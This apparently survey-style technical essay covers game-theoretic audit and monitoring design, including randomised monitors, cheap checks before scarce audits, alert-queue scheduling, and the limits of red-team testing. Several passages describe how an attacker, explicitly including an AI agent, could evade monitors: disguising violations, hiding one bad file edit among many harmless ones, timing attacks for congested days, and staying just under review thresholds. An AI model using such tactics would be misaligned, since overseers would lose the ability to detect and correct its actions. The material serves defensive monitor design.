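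In 2022 Dbouk and Shanbhag reversed the experimental result with a stronger test in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*. They rebuilt such mixtures from pairs of networks. With one common network design on CIFAR-10, the mixture scored 61.1% under the earlier kind of test but 40.7% under theirs, while a single network scored 45.7%. The mixture also did worse than the single network with the four other designs they tried and on three other image datasets. When they varied the probabilities, using the single network every time worked best.

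In a mixture of three networks from another method, each network withstood about 87% of the attacks designed for the others, which suggested that no single change to an image could fool all three. But the mixture scored 43% under the older test and only 15% under the stronger one. Designers can easily make the same mistake with monitors. If a red team fails to find an attack that works against several monitors at once, the red team may have been too weak.

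Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give an exact condition for when a mixture of classifiers beats the best single one. For each input, they add up the probabilities of all the classifiers that the attacker could fool individually, then subtract the largest total probability of classifiers that the attacker can fool with a single change. They call the difference the *matching penny gap*, after a game in which one player must guess which side of a coin the other has chosen. A mixture's error rate under attack equals the average error rate of its members minus the average gap. The mixture therefore beats the best single classifier exactly when the average gap is larger than the difference between its members' average error rate and the best classifier's error rate.

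Suppose an attacker can get 40% of violations past monitor 1 and 50% past monitor 2. These figures include 30% of violations that can get past either monitor, but only with a different change for each. If a fair coin picks the monitor, the attacker's change fails half the time on that 30%. This gap of 15 percentage points lowers the miss rate from the monitors' average of 45% to 30%, compared with 40% for monitor 1 alone. If only 5% of violations need different changes, and the others that can get past both monitors need only one, the gap is 2.5 points and the miss rate with a fair coin is 42.5%. In that case, no other probabilities do better than always using monitor 1.

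The same paper also shows that for any random binary classifier, a larger class contains a fixed classifier that does at least as well. If the random classifier chooses among several classifiers, its replacement is a weighted vote of all of them. Randomising over a class brings no benefit if the class contains every "flag if either fires" and "flag only if both fire" combination of its members. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) gives another way to remove randomness, by fixing a noisy classifier's random draws in advance while keeping its performance.

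This result differs from the example with five rewards, where a random threshold beat all 32 fixed classifiers, because the attacker here only wants to avoid a flag. A designer can carry out any random rule with one draw, as in Roussillon and Loiseau's method. The draw sets a cutoff, and any action whose flagging probability reaches it is flagged. The attacker's best choice is always the available action with the lowest flagging probability. Because this choice doesn't depend on the draw, the designer can find the draw with the fewest errors and use it every time.

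In the example with five rewards, the actions least likely to be flagged were also worth the least, so the attacker's best choice depended on the threshold, and randomising helped. An audit rule is more like that example when the attacker can choose how much to steal, and more like the image classifiers when all undetected violations are worth the same to the attacker.

The weighted vote also has to run every classifier on every input. It is the better choice for a company that can do this, but it does not help a company that can run only one monitor per action.

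### What a random rule needs in practice

The draws must stay hidden, so a company should not derive them from anything that the agent or an employee can read or influence, such as the time of day or the text of the action. Randomness can also create a weakness. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a defence for image classifiers against attackers who query them repeatedly, uses a fixed rule because adaptive attacks can defeat its random version.

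Repeated attempts weaken a random rule even if the attacker never learns the result of a draw. The two-monitor rule detects 55% of single attempts, but an attacker who can try five times without penalty gets at least one attack through 95% of the time. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues measure average error and do not analyse repeated attempts, but they note that several tries make success easier whenever a correct answer is not guaranteed. Repeating an attack does not help against a fixed rule that always catches it.

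Drawing a monitor afresh for each attempt works better here than keeping one draw for a whole session. A fixed draw prevents the attacker from waiting for a luckier one, but it also lets the attacker learn from failure. If the company blocks attack A, it is probably using monitor 1, so the attacker should switch to B. An attacker who does this gets through within two attempts 78% of the time, compared with 70% under fresh draws. Even with fresh draws, the company still has to limit the number of attempts. It can suspend an agent after a few alarms, or penalise each detected attempt heavily enough that trying again is not worthwhile.

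A random rule also treats like cases differently, since two employees may make identical payments and only one may be audited. Geary and Gouk note that existing regulations in some areas may limit the use of random classifiers, and suggest that lawmakers may need to reconsider those regulations. They also argue that fixed rules can be unfair. A rule that nobody gains by gaming may require knowingly rejecting some qualified applicants, while a more accurate rule may disadvantage honest people relative to those who game it. Choosing randomly between the two could discourage gaming without losing accuracy.

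That argument is easier to accept for audits than for final decisions. A random audit takes some of an innocent employee's time, but deciding loans by a random draw can deny an applicant the loan itself. An organisation can avoid much of the difficulty by randomising only who gets checked, as in the hospital game, and judging everyone it checks by the same standard.

If an AI agent's monitor blocks commands at random, it may block a harmless command that it allowed yesterday, so a programmer using the agent cannot learn which commands will be allowed. Random audits of the logs avoid this problem because they do not interrupt the work, but they find a violation only after it has happened.

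## Using a cheap monitor before a scarce audit

An organisation often has one cheap monitor and a few expensive audits, and it can use the monitor's results to decide what to audit. In the audit game of Blocki and colleagues, auditors choose targets without any evidence of what the attacker has done. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) adds an investigation stage before the audit, modelled on the preliminary reviews that financial auditors carry out, such as reading statements, interviewing key employees and looking for unusual changes to budgets.

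### Two stages and two budgets

The game has four steps.

1. The designer announces how likely it is to check each target, and how likely it is to audit each target after every possible set of results.
2. The attacker, who knows these probabilities, picks one target.
3. The designer carries out the checks. A check finds a clue on an attacked target with probability 1 − M, the true-positive rate, and on an untouched target with the lower probability F, the false-positive rate.
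4. The designer audits targets according to the clues.

Checks and audits have separate budgets. An audit never misses a violation, but a check may. A check alone carries no penalty for the attacker. As before, the attacker gets R for attacking a target if no audit follows and P if one does.

With 50 targets there are 2^50 possible sets of clues, more than a thousand trillion, and a complete plan needs an audit probability for every target after each set. The designer also chooses both the probability of a check and the probability of an audit after it. The chance of catching an attack contains the product of these two probabilities, which makes the problem non-convex, as such products did when the designer chose the penalty.

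Liu and Shen first shrink the plan by proving that, in some optimal plan, the decision to audit a target depends on only two clues, the target's own and the one on the target that the designer expects the attacker to choose. Clues on different targets are independent, so the designer can replace the effect of every other clue with an average. The products remain, so Liu and Shen then restrict the designer to rules that use only a target's own clue. This leaves two audit probabilities per target, one with a clue and one without, and the person who audits exports does not need to know what turned up on payments.

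### Why every clue leads to an audit

Under this restriction, at least one optimal rule audits every target on which a check finds a clue. Suppose the monitor checks a target every day, finds a clue in 80% of attacks and raises a false one on 8% of innocent days. For each percentage point that audits following a clue add to the chance of catching an attack, they add 0.1 points to the chance of auditing an innocent target. Audits without a clue add 4.6 points, because a clue is missing on 92% of innocent days but only 20% of attacks. The designer should therefore audit every target with a clue before auditing any without one. If that would catch more attacks than necessary, the designer should run fewer checks.

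### What the check saves

The equalising rule gives each target the audit probability d that holds the attacker to a chosen payoff. With a cheap check, d only has to hold when the target is attacked. If clues alone are to provide it, the designer checks the target with probability d / (1 − M). On a target that nobody attacks, only false clues lead to audits, so the expected number of audits is

d · F / (1 − M).

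In the earlier example, the auditors had to check the payment with probability 0.378. With F at 8% and 1 − M at 80%, the ratio F/(1 − M) is 0.1. The monitor runs on 47% of days, and the auditors do an average of 0.038 audits a day instead of 0.378. An attacker who targeted the payment would still face an audit with probability 0.378.

A weaker monitor that finds 40% of attacks and raises false clues 4% of the time gives the same saving but has to run on 94% of days. If the monitor finds only 30% of attacks and raises false clues 3% of the time, auditing only on clues cannot bring the probability of auditing an attack up to 0.378, even if the monitor runs every day. The auditors must then also audit 11% of the days without a clue, which raises the expected number of audits to 0.138.

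Checks also have a cost, and by the same formula, running them lowers the total cost when a check costs less than 1 − M − F times as much as an audit. For the stronger monitor, that limit is 0.72. If a check costs a tenth as much as an audit, protecting the payment costs the equivalent of 0.085 audits a day.

The monitor saves nothing on a target that the attacker attacks, because the auditors audit that target with probability d whether or not a clue prompts them. Liu and Shen conclude that the designer does not need to check the target it expects the attacker to choose. The next table applies this to the agent that makes one payment, one export and one file edit a day, with R at 10, 6 and 2 and P at −10. In the last row, the attacker can also do nothing.

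| Attacker's expected choice | Attacker's payoff | Audits a day without checks | Audits a day with checks | Checks a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | 2.44 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Export | 2.44 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.47 |
| File edit | 2 | 0.65 | 0.065 | 0.81 |
| Nothing | 0 | 1.04 | 0.104 | 1.30 |

The monitor saves the most audits when the attacker stays away from the audited targets. Deterring every violation used to take more audits than the company had, but with the monitor it takes about one every ten days, all of them on innocent actions.

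Auditors who use only a target's own clue give up some of the possible saving. In the first row, a clue on the payment would suggest that the attacker had targeted it, so the auditors could skip the export. If they checked the payment for a clue every day, the expected audits on the export would fall from 0.022 to about 0.005 a day. This would save roughly one audit every two months, and the extra checks might well cost more than that audit.

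### Searching for the best rule

For each target the attacker might choose, Liu and Shen look for the lowest payoff that the available audits can hold the attacker to. Forcing the payoff lower takes more audits, so a binary search can find this minimum. Suppose the company has 0.4 audits a day and expects an attack on the payment. The attacker's payoff must lie between −10 and 10, so the search starts at 0.

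- A payoff of 0 would take 0.554 audits, which is too many.
- A payoff of 5 would take 0.256, so the company can do better.
- A payoff of 2.5 would take 0.397, which just fits.
- A payoff of 1.25 would take 0.473, which is too many again.

Further halving closes in on 2.44. The designer then compares the results for all the targets, as in the one-stage game.

Each step is simple arithmetic when checks are plentiful, but when they are scarce it must also divide them among the targets to minimise audits. Liu and Shen state that this allocation problem is a second-order cone program, a kind of convex problem that standard software solves quickly, and that the whole method therefore solves only a polynomial number of convex problems.

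That claim appears to be mistaken. Suppose two identical targets, which nobody attacks, each need d = 0.4 and share half a check a day from the same 80% and 8% monitor. If the designer uses all the checks on one target, that target needs 0.04 audits and the other needs 0.4, for a total of 0.44. If the designer splits the checks evenly, each target needs 0.265 audits, for a total of 0.53. In a convex problem, the even split could not be worse than both one-sided plans. The paper's program contains the equation αβ = 1, but a cone constraint would need an inequality, and using one would allow solutions with reductions in audits that no real set of checks could achieve.

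The binary search still finds the best restricted rule if the solver finds the true minimum at each step. Liu and Shen used Gurobi, which can handle non-convex programs of this form, so their experimental results may be sound, but this does not guarantee that the search is fast. In the example, the second half of the checks on a target saves more audits than the first half, so a designer with few checks should give some targets all the checks they can use and others none.

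### Gains in simulation

Liu and Shen tested the method on synthetic games and averaged each result over 100 random instances. They drew rewards between 0 and 1, penalties between −1 and 0, and audit costs and true-positive rates between 0 and 1. They compared the method with a standard security game that had the same audit budget but no checks.

The main test had 50 targets, an audit budget of 5 and an investigation budget of 0.1. An average audit cost 0.5, so the designer could afford about ten. Liu and Shen varied the price of a check from a tenth to half the price of an audit, and the ratio of false-positive to true-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.5. At the lowest price, the investigation budget covered about two checks. They report a significant gain for the designer when checks were cheap and accurate.

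Another test reduced the audit budget to 1 or 3, used 30, 40 or 50 targets, and raised the investigation budget from 0.05 to 0.5. The designer's payoff rose with the investigation budget, and even small investigation budgets made a marked difference when audits were scarce.

Both tests give the two-stage designer a slightly larger total budget. A third test avoids this problem by giving the designer an audit budget of 1 and between 0.01 and 0.05 for checks. Liu and Shen then calculated the audit budget a designer without checks would need to do equally well. At every monitor accuracy they tried, the extra audit budget needed was much larger than the budget for checks. This supports the screening calculation, though only for random payoffs and for attackers who take the monitor's accuracy as given.

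### Clues that arrive together

The model treats clues on different targets as independent, but in a company they often have a common cause. A new supplier may make both payments and exports look odd, and a software update may do the same to thousands of harmless actions at once.

Correlation between targets' clues doesn't change the average number of audits under a rule that uses only each target's own clue, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. It doesn't change each target's detection probability either. But it undermines the proof that other targets' clues are uninformative. If every target shows a clue on the same morning, an update is a likelier cause than an attack, and a designer who looks at all the clues together can avoid audits that the restricted rule would waste.

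Linked clues do the most harm when the number of audits has a hard limit. Liu and Shen's budgets limit only the average number of audits. Suppose a monitor flags 100 actions on nine days out of ten and 1,100 on the tenth, an average of 200 a day, and the auditors can check at most 200 on any day. On a quiet day they audit every flag, so if the monitor finds 80% of violations, 80% are audited. On a busy day they can audit only 18% of the flags, so only about 15% of violations are audited. An attacker will therefore wait for a busy day if they can recognise one, or may create one if they can set off harmless alarms.

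*To Warn or Not to Warn* (2019) models alerts that arrive one by one during a day. For each type of alert, it multiplies the audit probability, the time per audit and the number of alerts, and the total across all types must stay within the day's budget. If the number of alerts of every type doubles, the auditor must halve the audit probabilities. The auditor can also warn a suspicious user immediately, before deciding whether to audit.

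Liu and Shen define the game so that the average number of audits must stay within budget whichever target the attacker chooses, but their programs enforce this only for the expected choice. In the last row of the table, the company expects no attack and plans for 0.104 audits a day. On a day when someone does attack the payment, the announced rule requires 0.554 audits on average. This matters little if attacks are rare and auditors can work extra hours. If the company cannot exceed its planned average, it must budget for 0.554 audits a day to make the threat credible, about half of the 1.04 it would need without the monitor.

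### A check the attacker can weaken

Liu and Shen fix the monitor's true-positive rate in advance, but an attacker who can disguise a violation will choose that rate as well as the target. Suppose the company relies on the last row and checks the payment with probability 0.625, so clues lead to an audit with probability 0.5. If the attacker finds a disguise that halves the monitor's true-positive rate to 40%, the audit probability falls to 0.25 and the fraudulent payment earns 10 − 0.25 × 20 = 5 on average. The disguise is worth using if it costs less than 5.

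A company that foresees the disguise can plan for 40%, but it saves less. It has to audit every payment that shows a clue and one in six of those that don't. The payment then takes 0.23 audits a day, compared with 0.05 under the original plan and 0.5 with no monitor.

Economists described this kind of disguise long before AI monitors existed. *Endogenous Inspectability* (Heyes, 1994) models a polluting firm that can spend money to make itself harder to inspect. One method is to build clean but useless parts of a plant for inspectors to find. An inspector who tests one outlet at random has a 1 in 21 chance of finding a single illegal outlet among 20 clean ones, and a 1 in 41 chance if the firm adds 20 more clean outlets. If an AI agent surrounded one bad file edit with many harmless ones, any monitor that samples edits would similarly be less likely to find the bad one.

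The safest rate to use in the saving formula is therefore the true-positive rate against the best available disguise. A rate measured on past violations will usually be too high, because nobody designed those violations to evade this monitor.

### When more detection brings congestion

A violator can also disguise a violation after it has been detected. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models an inspection game in which a regulator commits to a detection technology and a firm decides whether to break the rules. If the regulator catches and sanctions the firm, the firm can either stop or pay to redesign the violation so that the regulator has to detect it again. When sanctions are limited, the game has three kinds of equilibrium: the firm complies, it breaks the rules until the regulator recognises the violation, or it keeps redesigning.

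A simplified version with invented numbers shows how they arise. A violation earns the firm 1 a day until the regulator recognises it. The sanction is 3 and a redesign costs 5, so redesigning pays only if recognition takes more than 8 days.

| Days until recognition | What the firm does | Cases a year | Days of harm a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Keeps redesigning | 18 | 365 |
| 10 | Keeps redesigning | 36 | 365 |
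| 7 | Stops after the first case | 1 | 7 |
| 2 | Complies | 0 | 0 |

Cutting the delay from 20 days to 10 doubles the regulator's caseload and prevents no harm. In their full model, Jin and colleagues also find that AI monitoring reduces harm only if investment crosses a threshold. Below it, the extra detection can produce congestion instead of deterrence. The threshold rises if the firm also uses AI to make redesign cheaper. In the simplified version, if redesign costs 2 instead of 5, the regulator has to recognise violations within 5 days. *Adaptive Antitrust Agency Enforcement and the Use of AI* extends the argument to phishing, robocalls and investment scams, where such evasion is already common.

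Human review makes the congestion worse. If false alarms delay each review by two days, the 7 days in the table become 9 and the firm goes back to redesigning. Jin and colleagues conclude that when AI flags need human review and reviewers are short of time, the false-positive rate matters as much as the intensity of detection.

A calculation for a single day gives the same result. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of which are violations, and auditors can check 200 randomly chosen flagged actions.

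| Monitor | 1 − M | F | Actions flagged | Chance that a violation gets an audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 2% | 2,008 | 8.0% |
| More sensitive | 95% | 4% | 4,009 | 4.7% |
| More precise | 80% | 1% | 1,008 | 15.9% |

The more sensitive monitor finds more violations, but fewer of them reach an auditor. When flags far outnumber audits, the chance that a violation is audited is roughly the number of audits per action multiplied by (1 − M) / F, the true-positive rate divided by the false-positive rate. This ratio is the inverse of the one in the saving formula. Halving the false-positive rate therefore helps about as much as doubling the true-positive rate. Auditors could instead take the highest scores first, but that amounts to raising the threshold, and an attacker can learn to score below it.

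AI companies already flag far more transcripts than people can read. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports, from Anthropic's disclosures, that the company's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week and that people review about 50 of them, or one in 2,000. A flagged violation may be much more likely than this to reach a person, because AI agents often review the flags first and pass on the suspicious ones. But the audit then depends on the error rates of the AI review, and with this many flags, people cannot follow a rule of auditing every clue.

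Incentives can also increase the number of false alarms. In *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, Takáts (2011) studies banks that must report suspected money laundering and are fined if they fail to. When the fines are too high, banks file so many reports that investigators learn less from them. A team that is held responsible for violations its monitor misses, but not for false alarms, has the same reason to set the threshold too low.

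Reviewers also become more selective when they are busy. *Queue & AI* (2026) models people who check AI outputs while other tasks wait. As the queue grows, each minute of review delays more work, so the best policy is to check only the outputs most likely to contain errors. This policy is sensible when errors occur by chance, but an attacker can exploit it by acting when the queue is long and keeping the violation's apparent risk just below the review threshold.

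*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the load exceeds it, the organisation must slow the agents, pause low-priority ones or add reviewers. Slowing the agents keeps a growing backlog from lowering the audit probability that the attacker faces. The paper also recommends planting known errors among the cases and recording how many the reviewers catch. This would show whether audits under heavy load still find what Liu and Shen assume in their model that audits always find.

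## Solving large audit queues with learned opponents

In the games so far, the designer could list every target and work out a probability for each. At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open patient records about 1.8 million times on a workday, and the hospital's monitors raise more than 30,000 alerts, far more than its privacy officials can check. *Get Your Workload in Order* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2018) models how to choose which of these alerts to audit.

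A large audit queue has many types of alert, each with its own auditing time and value to an attacker. Nearly all the alerts come from ordinary work, and their numbers change from day to day. A complete audit policy must therefore specify which alerts to check under each combination of counts. With seven types and up to 99 alerts of each, there are a hundred trillion combinations, and the designer may also want to randomise the policy.

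### Caps and a random order

Yan and colleagues make the problem manageable by considering only simple rules. Each alert type has a cap on how much of the audit budget the auditors can spend on it. The auditors work through the types in some order, moving on when they reach a type's cap or run out of its alerts. The caps are fixed, but the designer draws the order at random.

Suppose a company can audit 10 alerts a day, at most 6 of them export alerts and at most 8 payment alerts. Each day it tosses a coin to decide which type to audit first.

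| Alerts that day | Type audited first | Exports audited | Payments audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 exports, 20 payments | Exports | 4 of 4 | 6 of 20 |
| 4 exports, 20 payments | Payments | 2 of 4 | 8 of 20 |
| 30 exports, 5 payments | Exports | 6 of 30 | 4 of 5 |
| 30 exports, 5 payments | Payments | 5 of 30 | 5 of 5 |

If both kinds of day are equally common, a theft that raises an export alert has a 47% chance of an audit, the average of the four shares in the third column. A theft that raises a payment alert has a 62.5% chance. Yan and colleagues also calculate detection probabilities by averaging over random draws of the number of innocent alerts. They use past logs to estimate how this number varies, assuming attacks are too rare to affect the counts. Each potential attacker then picks the record with the highest expected payoff, or none, and the designer tries to minimize the attackers'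 total payoff.

This restricted problem is still NP-hard, even when only one order is allowed, which means no known method solves every case quickly. Yan and colleagues therefore use two searches, one inside the other.

The inner search takes the caps as given and finds the best probabilities for the orders. Seven types can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so the search uses column generation. It starts with a single random order and solves a linear program. It then builds a promising new order one type at a time, adds that order to the program if it would improve the mixture, and solves again.

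The outer search chooses the caps. It starts with caps high enough to cover almost any day's alerts, then tries shrinking each one and keeps the change that helps most. When shrinking a single cap no longer helps, it tries shrinking pairs of caps, then larger groups.

Yan and colleagues checked both searches on an artificial case with five attackers, eight files and four alert types, small enough to solve exactly. When caps shrank in steps of 20%, the result was within 1% of the optimum on average, although the outer search tried only about 2.5% of the possible caps. With 10 audits for an average of 19 alerts, the exact solution capped every type at three audits and randomised over four of the 24 orders.

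### Results on hospital and credit data

The main test used 28 workdays of Vanderbilt's access logs. An alert meant that an employee and a patient shared a last name, a department or an address, or lived close together. Combinations of these signs gave seven alert types, averaging about 420 alerts a day in total. Yan and colleagues sampled 50 employees and 50 patients and assumed that every employee was a potential attacker. A second test used 1,000 German credit applications and five alert types.

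They compared their rule with three simpler ones: a random order with good caps, random caps with the best orders for them, and auditing the most damaging types first without caps. Their rule gave the designer a clearly lower loss on both datasets. Auditing the most damaging types first tended to do very badly, because attackers could predict which alerts the auditors would not reach. A random order came close to their rule at a budget of 20 audits, where the best caps left only three types to audit and the order mattered less.

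In the hospital test, the designer's loss fell to zero at 90 audits a day. Yan and colleagues take this to mean that every potential attacker was deterred, but 90 looks low for the payoffs they chose. A violation gave the attacker between 10 and 27 if missed and −15 if caught, minus 1 for the attempt in either case. Under the equalising rule from the audit game, deterrence then requires a detection probability of between 36% and 62%, depending on the alert type. If attackers can trigger all seven types, that means about 180 audits on an average day. Auditing a larger share of the alerts on quiet days reduces the number needed, and the sampled employees may not have been able to trigger every type. Even so, a hospital should not assume that 90 audits a day are enough.

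Yan and colleagues say they chose the payoffs ad hoc and do not know how sensitive the results are to them. The comparison with simpler rules is therefore more informative than the budget at which the loss reaches zero.

### An attacker who watches the queue

In Yan and colleagues' game, the attacker acts before the day's alerts come in, so it cannot wait for a busy day. In the example with exports and payments, a thief who could wait for a day with 30 export alerts would lower the chance of an audit from 47% to 18%.

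*Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (Tong, Laszka and colleagues, 2019) models a game over many periods, so the attacker can wait. Each period, the attacker sees how many alerts are waiting, which ones the auditors have already checked, and which ones its own attacks raised. It also knows the designer's mixed strategy, but not the current draw from it. The designer sees only the number of unaudited alerts of each type.

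One attack can raise many alerts, and auditing any of them exposes it. If the auditors check a share s of the alerts of some type, an attack that raised n of them escapes with probability about (1 − s)^n. In Tong and colleagues' data, an attack through Heartbleed, a software flaw, raises 4 alerts of a type that averages 1,600 false alerts per half-hour and 10 of a type that averages 17,400. Spending 1,000 audits on the first type would catch the attack about 98% of the time, compared with about 45% for the second. The better choice depends on what is in the queue, so a good policy has to respond to the current counts.

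Tong and colleagues use neural networks for this. The designer's network takes the current counts and outputs the share of the audit budget to spend on each alert type. The attacker's network takes everything the attacker can see and outputs a probability for each kind of attack.

### The double-oracle loop

There are too many possible networks to compare them all. The *double-oracle* method finds a small set of good ones by building up the game a little at a time. An oracle here is any procedure that finds a best response.

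1. Start with one or a few policies for each side, such as splitting the budget evenly.
2. Calculate the designer's loss for every pair of policies. Treat the results as a small zero-sum game and solve it for each side's equilibrium mixture.
3. Find the attacker's best response to the designer's mixture, and the designer's best response to the attacker's mixture. These may be policies that neither side has used before.
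4. If either response does better than the current mixture, add it to that side's policies and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

If the best responses are exact, then when the loop stops, neither side can gain by switching to a policy outside the small game, so the small game's solution is also an equilibrium of the full game.

The earlier example with rewards from 1 to 5 is small enough to work through by hand. The penalty is 2.5, and false alarms add 9.5F to the designer's loss. The loop starts with a designer who never flags anything and an attacker who always takes 5.

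| Round | Designer's equilibrium mixture | Attacks in the small game | Designer's loss in the small game | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never flag | 5 | 5.00 | Threshold 5 |
| 2 | Threshold 5 | 5 | 2.79 | Attack 4 |
| 3 | Threshold 5 (0.4), never flag (0.6) | 4, 5 | 4.11 | Threshold 4 |
| 4 | Threshold 5 (0.4), threshold 4 (0.6) | 4, 5 | 3.18 | Attack 3 |
| 5 | Thresholds 5 and 4 (0.4 each), never flag (0.2) | 3, 4, 5 | 3.49 | Threshold 3 |
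| 6 | Thresholds 5 and 4 (0.4 each), threshold 3 (0.2) | 3, 4, 5 | 3.47 | Nothing |

The sixth round gives the same mixture as the formulas did, and the loop never uses thresholds 1 and 2 or attacks worth 1 and 2. In earlier rounds, the loss in the small game can be misleadingly low. In round 2 it is 2.79, but an attacker free to take 4 would raise it to 4.29.

Each side has to respond to the other's whole mixture, because the example would never settle if each responded only to the other's latest choice. The designer answers attack 5 with threshold 5, the attacker moves to 4, the designer lowers the threshold to 4, the attacker moves to 3, and the designer lowers it to 3. The attacker then does best to take 5 again and accept the penalty, and the cycle restarts. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) reports such oscillation when a defender learns by repeated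 best response, and describes the method as impractical for running a real system.

In a large queue, finding a best response is itself hard. Tong and colleagues use *reinforcement learning*, in which a program improves a policy by trial and error. One network chooses actions in a simulation while another learns to predict the eventual reward from those actions. The program uses these predictions to adjust the first network. At the start of each simulated run, it draws a policy from the opponent's current mixture, so the learner can treat the opponent as part of the environment.

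Training each policy takes 500 runs of 400 steps. The loop is not guaranteed to stop, because there are infinitely many possible networks, but in Tong and colleagues' experiments it usually stopped within 10 rounds.

### Tests on intrusion and fraud

The first test used recorded traffic from a small network and Suricata, an open-source program that raises alerts on suspicious traffic. Tong and colleagues multiplied the number of false alerts by 100 to imitate a larger organisation, producing an average of about 92,000 every half-hour. The auditors could check between 500 and 1,500 of them.

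When the attacker was trained to respond to each rule, the learned policy lost about 50% less than splitting the budget evenly. Auditing by Suricata's built-in priorities did worse than the even split because the attacker could choose attacks whose alerts the auditors rarely reached.

The second test used card payments, with three kinds of fraud and an average of 96 false alerts per half-hour, of which the auditors could check 10 to 30. The learned policy typically lost at least 25% less than the alternatives, which included Yan and colleagues' method. That method sometimes did worse than an even split because it plans for one period at a time, while the attacker adapts over several. It was also too slow to run on the larger intrusion problem.

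The learned policy requires an estimate of how many attacks the attacker can carry out. When this estimate was wrong, the designer's loss rose by about 5% in the intrusion test and by less than 10% in the fraud test. Tong and colleagues did not test the effect of errors in the other payoffs.

They also left out one of the eight recorded attacks because it raised no alerts in Suricata. This makes sense when comparing audit rules, since no rule can find an attack that never enters the queue. But a real attacker would choose that attack, so an organisation should look for gaps in its monitoring before it spends much effort on ordering alerts.

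### Later versions of the method

*SAC-AP* (Chavali, Gupta and Saxena, 2022) keeps the same loop and the same two datasets but changes the learning method to soft actor-critic, which rewards a policy for staying somewhat random during training so that it tries more alternatives before settling. Its reported losses are up to 30% lower than those from Tong and colleagues' method. The advantage was largest when audits were scarce. In the intrusion test, it was 21% with 500 audits and 5% with 1,500. A lower loss is evidence of a better audit rule only if both rules face equally capable attackers, because a method that trains a weaker attacker will also produce a lower loss.

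*Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing* (Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka, 2026) applies the loop to navigation apps. The attacker sends false traffic reports to misdirect drivers, and the defender decides from recent travel times whether to raise an alarm. Each false alarm carries a fixed penalty. On three road networks, the learned detector did 4%, 34% and 14% better than the best alternative defence.

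*A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2026) extends the method to simulated networks of up to 10,000 devices. A small neural network selects the few devices that seem to matter most, and the learner chooses actions only on those. This method had the highest average payoff at every network size, but each result comes from only two training runs. The payoff is also averaged over attacker and defender, so it does not show how much the defender gained.

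Eghtesad and colleagues note that the loop is certain to reach an equilibrium only if the best responses are exact, and trained networks just approximate them. Lanier and Vorobeychik argue that nearly best responses lead to a near-equilibrium. Both can be right, because if training always came within some ε of the true best response, neither side could gain more than ε by deviating once the loop stopped.

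Nobody knows ε. Lanier and Vorobeychik show that if ignoring most devices reduces a player's payoff by at most Δ at any one decision, the total loss is at most Δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on the next step's payoff relative to the present one. With their γ of 0.99, the total loss can be 100 times Δ, and calculating Δ would require the exact solution that the method is meant to avoid.

Some users stop after a fixed number of rounds to save time, as *Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) does. A rule from an unfinished loop may have a weakness that the next attacker would have found, as the designer's mixture did in round 4 of the example.

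### What a red team can prove

Like a human red team, a trained attacker looks for a best response to the audit rule and may miss it.

Let L(x) be the designer's worst-case loss under rule x, and R(x) the largest loss that the red team manages to cause. L(x) covers every possible attack, including the red team's, so R(x) is a lower bound on L(x). A better attacker might cause a larger loss. The losses that Tong and colleagues report against their trained attackers are also lower bounds.

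A lower bound can still be enough for choosing between rules. Suppose the red team comes within e of the worst case for every candidate rule, so that L(x) ≤ R(x) + e. The designer picks the rule x̂ that tests best, while the rule with the lowest worst-case loss is x\*. Then

L(x̂) ≤ R(x̂) + e ≤ R(x\*) + e ≤ L(x\*) + e.

The first step uses the assumption about the red team. The second holds because x̂ had the lowest test loss of all the candidates, and the third holds because the red team never overstates a loss. The chosen rule is therefore at most e worse than the best candidate.

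Real tests also contain chance errors. If each measured loss can be off by up to s in either direction, the same argument shows that the chosen rule can be up to e + 2s worse than the best. With 200 attempts per rule and a miss rate near 50%, s is about 7 percentage points, so chance alone could lead the designer to a rule 14 points worse than the best.

The red team should also try to maximise the designer's loss, which can differ from the attacker's gain. In the audit game where a stolen export was worth 6 to the thief and cost the company 20, a red team that tried to maximise the thief's profit could miss the company's worst outcome.

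### When testing picks the wrong rule

The bound depends on the red team coming close to the worst case for every rule. Let g(x) = L(x) − R(x) be the part of the worst-case loss that the red team misses. The steps of the proof then give

L(x̂) − L(x\*) ≤ g(x̂) − g(x\*).

If the red team misses the same amount of loss under every rule, the right-hand side is zero and the designer still picks the best rule, although the tests understate its loss. The designer can pick the wrong rule when the red team is weaker against some rules than others.

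Suppose a red team in the five-reward example tries only the attacks worth 4 and 5, because nobody thinks of taking less.

| Rule | Loss the red team finds | Worst-case loss | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 5 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 0 |
| Threshold 4 | 3.45 | 3.95 | 0.50 |
| Threshold 5 (0.4), threshold 4 (0.6) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 0.50 |
| Thresholds 5 and 4 (0.4 each), threshold 3 (0.2) | 3.47 | 3.47 | 0 |

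The third rule does best in the tests, although the fourth has the lowest worst-case loss. Even the fixed threshold of 4 does slightly better in the tests than the optimal mixture. The third rule does best because it never flags an action worth 3, which avoids false alarms and adds no loss against a red team that never takes 3. It is the mixture from round 4 of the loop, the best possible rule against an attacker who knows only attacks 4 and 5. A designer who tunes and tests a rule against the same red team is likely to end up with one like this.

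In Tong and colleagues' fraud test, Yan and colleagues' rule beat the learned policy against a simple attacker who chose the most damaging attacks within its budget. The margin was 8% with a small audit budget and 13% with a large one, so a designer who tested with only that attacker would have chosen Yan and colleagues' rule. But with the large audit budget, an attacker who planned more carefully could make that rule's results nearly 18% worse, while the learned policy held up well. The randomised image classifiers that Dbouk and Shanbhag retested had similarly looked strong because earlier tests used attacks that were too weak.

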